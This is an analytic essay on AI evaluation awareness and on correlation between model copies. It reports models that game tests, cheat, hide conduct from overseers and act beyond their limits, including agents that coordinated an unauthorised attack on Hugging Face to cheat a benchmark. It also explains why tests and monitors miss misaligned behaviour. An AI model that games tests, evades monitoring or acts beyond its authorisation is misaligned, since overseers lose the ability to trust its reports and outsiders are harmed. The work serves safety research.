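In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for signs that models recognize tests. They studied 15 openly available models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights and reported that the signal grew with model size, following a power law. However, three of their four model families included only one or two sizes, and the largest Gemma 3 model didn't fit its family's trend. They also excluded Alibaba's Qwen models, which didn't follow the pattern, because they suspected those models had seen test questions in training.

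Manek tested more sizes within each family and found no such law. In Gemma 2, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.76 for the smallest model to 0.59 for the largest. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and partly recovered as size increased, and Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 openly available models could tell test conversations from real use. A tenfold increase in size raised AUROC by only about 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17. The best model, Qwen3 14B, reached 0.71, below the 0.82 people had reached on similar material. Some of this apparent awareness was only sensitivity to format. When the tests and the real use each included both exam-style and casual prompts, one Gemma 2 model's AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.51,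 barely better than guessing.

The trend is clearer among the leading companies' models. Li and colleagues tested 12 models and found AUROCs from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three American companies scored highest in its family. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説* describes an OpenAI chart in which newer and higher-tier models show more awareness on every test. A research laboratory cited in Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) says Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. Successive releases differ in training as well as size, so these comparisons don't show which of the two explains the trend.

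Studies that follow a single model through training give better evidence about the cause. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run focused on capabilities. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that reasoning about grading and oversight, which it calls "metagaming", emerged in OpenAI's o3 before any safety training. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

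Reinforcement learning probably encourages this habit. If a coding agent gets a reward when its code passes hidden checks, working out what those checks test will often help it. The agent can learn to do this without having a secret goal, and it may later try to work out what a safety test is checking for in the same way.

### Changing what the model believes

A model that recognises tests won't necessarily behave differently in them. To find out, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

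Apollo Research and OpenAI edited models' written reasoning to see how remarks about being tested affected covert actions, such as lying, secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, removing these remarks led to more covert actions, and adding them led to fewer. Training against deception reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4%, but it also made the model mention tests more openly. Part of the reduction may therefore disappear when the model detects no sign of a test.

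Anthropic has tried suppressing the internal activity associated with tests. In Claude Opus 4.6, this modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions but had little effect on other behaviour, according to the system card (a developer's report on a new model) quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Results were similar for the later Claude Mythos Preview, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. A third-party summary of its card, *Evaluation Awareness*, adds that Mythos Preview still misbehaved less with its awareness suppressed than Opus 4.6 did normally. Suppression reportedly increased deception more sharply in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, but that its awareness of them had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

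These experiments may understate the effect, because suppression reduced what Opus 4.6 said about tests much more than it reduced its unspoken awareness of them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) checks the method on a model trained to behave differently in tests. Telling this model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the difference, while changing its internal activity worked less well. Telling it that it was "deployed" also had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can test a model that is already in use.

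A small experiment gives the clearest hint that the effect on behaviour is growing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a shortcut that amounted to cheating. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.1 cheated 53% of the time, compared with 57% without the line, and Fable 5.2 cheated 7% of the time, compared with 34%. peralice tested only one task, over a couple of days, and calls the work very tentative.

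Anthropic's own figures also rose with that generation. Its researchers use a judge model to assess whether awareness of a test, visible in a model's internal activity, shaped a specific choice. The judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The change could have been as small as adding a polite disclaimer each time, or as large as abandoning a theft.

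Many models show no such effect. A 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), measured how much models' compliance changed between the two kinds of setting and found a gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. So the evidence that models are getting better at recognising tests is much stronger than the evidence that this ability has a steadily growing effect on their behaviour.

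### Worse in the test

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found in November 2026 that all six models they studied respected warnings less often in a test of this behavior than in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well during tests and badly afterwards.

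The models noticed the test. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But many misunderstood the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material.

Suppose a coding agent opens a file and finds a note telling it not to change the settings. It leaves the settings alone if it thinks the examiners want it to respect warnings, but ignores the note if it thinks they planted it as a distraction from its job. An agent could make the mistake of acting on a guess about the examiners while sincerely trying to do what its developers want.

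Hsu and Arnesen didn't assign these guesses at random, so the cases where models guessed correctly may have had clearer warnings. The test cases also only roughly matched the real ones. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore mislead us about how often a model misbehaves and still be useful for comparing models.

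### Strategy, role-play or a reasonable reaction

A model that behaves differently in tests may be hiding how it normally behaves, but it may also be playing a part or reacting sensibly to a fake situation. Suppose an agent is told to free disk space and finds a customer database marked "do not delete". A strategic agent obeys the label while someone is watching, because disobedience could lead its developers to retrain it. A role-playing agent treats the scene as a story and does what its character would do, so it might delete the database if the story seems to be about a rogue AI. A sensible agent might delete a database it knows is fake, since no customer loses anything, but would never delete a real one.

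Most tests can't distinguish these explanations because they change two beliefs at once. An agent that recognises a test usually believes both that somebody is watching and that the consequences aren't real. Researchers would learn more by varying these beliefs separately. The most informative case is a database that the agent believes is real and unwatched. The strategic agent would delete it if it had something to gain, while the sensible one would leave it alone. To identify role-play, researchers could keep the database and the supervision the same but change the story, for example from one about a rogue AI to one about a loyal assistant.

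Nayan and colleagues' experiments come close to separating the two beliefs. On average, 35 openly available models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests in their original wording. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Models that behaved well only for examiners should not have become more careful after being told that the situation was real. A simpler explanation is that both statements made the request seem more serious. These models were small, though, and much stronger ones might respond differently.

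Fable 5.2's result fits strategy better, but the model may instead have taken the added line, which described the task as a measure of its behaviour, as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome. Researchers could check this by adding a plain request to avoid shortcuts, without mentioning a test, or by describing the task as a benchmark of speed. If the plain request reduced cheating just as much, the model might only have needed clearer instructions. Strategy would be more likely if cheating fell only when the prompt suggested that someone was judging the model's honesty.

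Anthropic's suppression experiments are ambiguous for another reason. The Opus 4.6 card suggests that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, since a suspicious request looks like both a test and misuse. If so, suppressing that thought could make the model more gullible without revealing any hidden willingness to help criminals. Researchers could check whether the same internal activity appears during real attempts at misuse. If it does, the model will probably be as cautious in real use as it is in tests.

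Models that do act strategically aren't necessarily hostile. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes recent models that seem to take account of how training will change them but give benign reasons for doing so. For example, GLM-5.3's stated concern was that dishonest solutions would "poison training data". Such reasons are reassuring only if they are the real ones. Even when a model hides its conduct for a good cause, its developer is left with misleading test results.

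### What tests can still expose

In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios designed to tempt Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail and worse, because the model had often said that it was in a test, according to the system card quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic didn't trust the model's behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator later declined to judge another model's alignment for a similar reason.

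A misaligned model can still reveal its misalignment if it mistakes a test for real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, when asked to classify records, recognised between 98.9% and 100% of traditional tests as tests, depending on the category.

Suppose a misaligned model never defects when it recognises a test, but defects 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it fails to recognise 1.1% of tests, it defects in about 0.011% of all tests. A thousand independent tests would then have about a 90% chance of producing no defection. Repeating the same test would be even less likely to reveal a defection, because a model that recognises a test once will probably recognise it again.

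More realistic tests could restore most of the protection. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them. GPT-5.2 classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and the rate for these simulations was at most 2.6 times as high, or about 14%. In the same calculation, the model would take at least 86% of the tests for real use, and the chance of seeing no defection in a thousand tests would be only about 0.02%. But ordinary conversations seldom offer a chance to escape or steal anything, so the model might have no reason to defect. OpenAI also warns that small inconsistencies in simulated tool replies can reveal the simulation to an agent, and that stronger models are better at spotting them.

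The opposite mistake doesn't expose the misalignment, because a misaligned model that mistakes a real conversation for a test will behave well in it, like the password thief that suspected a trap.

A model that correctly concludes it isn't being tested may also be wrong to think it isn't being monitored. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model, built to work on its own for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, but staff were monitoring the model's work, so they could suspend access and write new tests based on what they saw. The account shows that monitoring real use can reveal behaviour that tests miss, but it doesn't show that the model was trying to avoid attention.

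This protection will also weaken if models learn to judge when they are being monitored. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may already understand their oversight better than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Studies of evaluation awareness mostly measure whether models can tell tests from real use. They provide much less evidence on whether a model doing real work can tell which of its actions will be checked, though misjudging this is the mistake most likely to expose it after release.

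## Whether copies and successive versions act alike

A misaligned instance that misjudges how it is being monitored may reveal its misalignment. What a developer can learn from this about other instances, or about other models, depends on how alike they are. Multiple-choice tests show that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models do so more often. The most striking evidence about copies of one model comes from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company after finding a way to message each other.

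### The same wrong answers

Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the formula

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. If two models each get 90% of a set of four-option questions right, their chance agreement is about 81%, so agreeing on 90% of the questions gives them a similarity of about 0.46. If they each got only half the questions right, their chance agreement would be a third, and the same 90% agreement would give them a similarity of 0.85. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

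Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

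More accurate models also agreed more often. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' statistical model predicts 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. Closely related models can agree even more often. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them a version that can also read images, gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

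A baseline that assumes models choose among wrong answers at random underestimates how often unrelated models would agree, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of mistaken models choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the last, two unrelated models will agree 54% of the time when both are wrong. The questions that strong models still miss may also be the ones with the most convincing wrong options, or with errors in the answer key. Some of the rise in similarity could therefore come from the questions, even if the models aren't becoming more alike.

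Shared mistakes are also weaker evidence of similar behavior than shared aims are. Two models trained on similar data may choose the same wrong answer in a chemistry test yet differ completely in whether they would deceive their developers.

Shared mistakes could affect whether people catch a misaligned AI. titotal expected AIs from different developers to misjudge their chances of success independently, so that some would attack too early. If stronger models misjudge in the same way, there would be fewer independent chances for one to attack too early, even with the same number of AIs planning to.

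Shared mistakes can also weaken monitoring, because developers often use one model to check another's work. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time, even though the Llama model was more capable. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

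### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for each other through a shared internal service. On 11 July, many of these agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

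METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the research model as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release.

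The agents were trying to cheat on the test, ExploitGym, by finding clues at Hugging Face about how it was scored. Roughly 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways around the rules had usually been given one of these. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

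The agents behaved more uniformly than the figure of 700 out of 1,200 suggests. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack joined it. Most of the non-participants outside this group had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived after it. Before the attack, agents on the board worked mainly on other ways to cheat, though a few helped each other look for genuine solutions.

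However, the 1,200 were a small share of the tens of thousands of instances. The rest may have had solvable tasks or never found the board, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused. Whether an instance faced the choice depended largely on its task and what it happened to discover, and most of the instances that faced it chose the same way.

A few agents objected. Readers discussing the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quote one that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to avoid it, though the quoted reasoning doesn't mention telling anyone. They also point out that another agent vetoed a plan to deceive people at Hugging Face. That agent had already found the stolen credentials and made the first breakthrough in the attack, so its limits don't seem to have ruled out taking part.

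The agents also shared a false belief. Within hours, they had worked out answers that would have passed the test. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they concluded that a second check would disqualify any answer obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version didn't have.

### How messages make copies alike

Only about 20% of the agents took part in the attack until one of them confirmed that a first step had worked. The share then rose quickly to over 90%. The agents were copies of one model, so their shared disposition might explain some of the participation, but the rise suggests that their messages to each other mattered too.

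A simple model shows how communication can make different copies act alike. Suppose each of a hundred copies joins an attack only after a certain number of others have joined. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on. Only the first acts if the copies can't communicate, but if they can, the first prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and eventually all hundred join.

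Now suppose the second copy joins only after two others have acted, instead of one. The first copy acts, nobody follows, and the attack ends there. Two groups that differ in one member can therefore behave very differently. Communication makes the copies within a group more alike, but it can also make it harder to predict one group's behaviour from another's.

The agents on the board didn't always cooperate smoothly. Some ignored requests to wait, and one accidentally impersonated another. But some took risks for the group. Certain agents sought out others with little time left on their own tasks and persuaded them to run experiments that could make them fail. One agent proposed a risky way to gather information for everyone, then withdrew its own contribution because it might spoil its score. This partly answers Shah's doubt about whether similar AIs would cooperate. Copies with separate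 tasks did help each other, even somewhat to their own detriment, though their own scores still mattered to some of them.

OpenAI's training may have encouraged this. OpenAI says it usually keeps agents isolated but lets them delegate work and communicate in a fraction of cases. An agent that has learned to treat messages from other agents as part of its job may follow them where nobody intended it to.

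Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model could pass its safety tests and still become widely misaligned in use. Suppose an unusually ambitious task leads one instance to adopt a dangerous goal. Other instances might pick up the goal from notes it leaves in shared code, or from its posts on the internet. With enough access, the instance might also change the instructions or memory files that other instances receive. An instance with a long-term goal would have a reason to spread it, because other instances would then work toward it too.

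The post's real-world example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X for a period in 2025. Redwood Research treats this as a quirk that spread during use. It illustrates how public text can affect many conversations, but it doesn't show that an instance deliberately recruited others. Redwood Research considers the dangerous version still quite unlikely with current models, because they are bad at planning over long periods and at staying hidden.

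When behavior spreads through messages between instances, one instance's behavior is weaker evidence of how the rest will behave. In the earlier calculations, copies resembled each other because they had the same weights, and a developer could learn about that resemblance by testing them before release. If the resemblance comes from messages, a developer might run a thousand isolated tests and find nothing wrong with a model whose instances would all misbehave once connected.

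### What a pooled rate hides

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published counts from a simpler setting. In July 2026, it ran a simulated hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. There were nineteen such actions in all, seventeen by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two in a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs therefore divide as follows:

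| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall rate of 8% doesn't describe any of these models well, and the 21% for Mythos 5 doesn't show that each copy had about a one-in-five chance of misbehaving. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved within the rules, though agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them.

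AISI tested agents again in a full simulation, with no real targets. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A 29.2% attack rate could mean that each copy has the same independent 29.2% chance of attacking in every scenario, or that Astra always attacks in 29.2% of the scenarios and never in the others. In the first case, ten runs of any one scenario have about a 97% chance of including an attack, and one copy's attack doesn't help predict what the next copy will do in that scenario. In the second, ten runs of a randomly chosen scenario have about a 71% chance of including no attacks, but if one copy attacks, the next will certainly attack in that scenario too. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to run each scenario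 many times and compare the variation within scenarios to the variation between them.

A newer version can behave better than its predecessor in one setting and worse in another. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, the opposite of AISI's ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

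None of these rates measures how often models would act this way in public use. AISI switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking, as OpenAI did in its ExploitGym runs. METR thinks such filters would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face. Removing the filters reveals more about what a model tends to do, but the tests also put agents in unusually tempting situations, with instructions to hack and sometimes no legitimate way to succeed.

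### Whether the heterogeneity safeguard worked

The Hugging Face incident was a warning because agents misbehaved badly before they were capable of anything close to decisive harm, and people found out. OpenAI deactivated the research model and invited outside investigators. One of them, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a "major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

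But differences among the agents did little to expose it. The heterogeneity safeguard relies on a hasty minority exposing a patient majority, and nearly every agent on the board was hasty. The agents also made little effort to hide from people. In the cases that METR examined, agents that wanted to alter the records of their own work said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not humans. If nearly all the agents had instead been patient and wanted to hide from people, their behavior might have gone unnoticed.

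The agents' limited aims probably made them easier to catch. Redwood Research points out that an AI that cares only about its current task may take more risks because it can't wait for a better opportunity. The agents at Hugging Face would stop running when their tasks ended, so they had little reason to wait. Hubinger's deceptive AI, whose copies all want the same thing in the long run, would have much more. Redwood Research also warns that attempts to spread misalignment may be concentrated where they can succeed, in which case catching a few early failures wouldn't rule out a later success.

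OpenAI's agents had already been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and on 26 June one gained administrator access to the shared service. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, worked on the security weakness, erased the service's contents and restarted its experiments on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again the next day. By METR's timeline, an early blunder did occur, but OpenAI's response dealt mainly with the software and left the agents' tendency to misuse it in place.

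OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The main coordinating agents had already stopped running by the time Hugging Face acted, for reasons METR couldn't determine. A victim with weaker security might have noticed the break-in much later.

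The incident at AISI is closer to how the safeguard is supposed to work. On 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its systems. Staff traced it to a single run and stopped all the related tests within an hour. They then reviewed the other runs and found misbehaviour that had begun three days earlier. Staff discovered several misbehaving agents because one attracted more attention than the others and they treated its behaviour as a reason to check the rest.

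Such a check is harder with hundreds of agents. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary didn't make clear that the agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. They saw no evidence that Sol had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.
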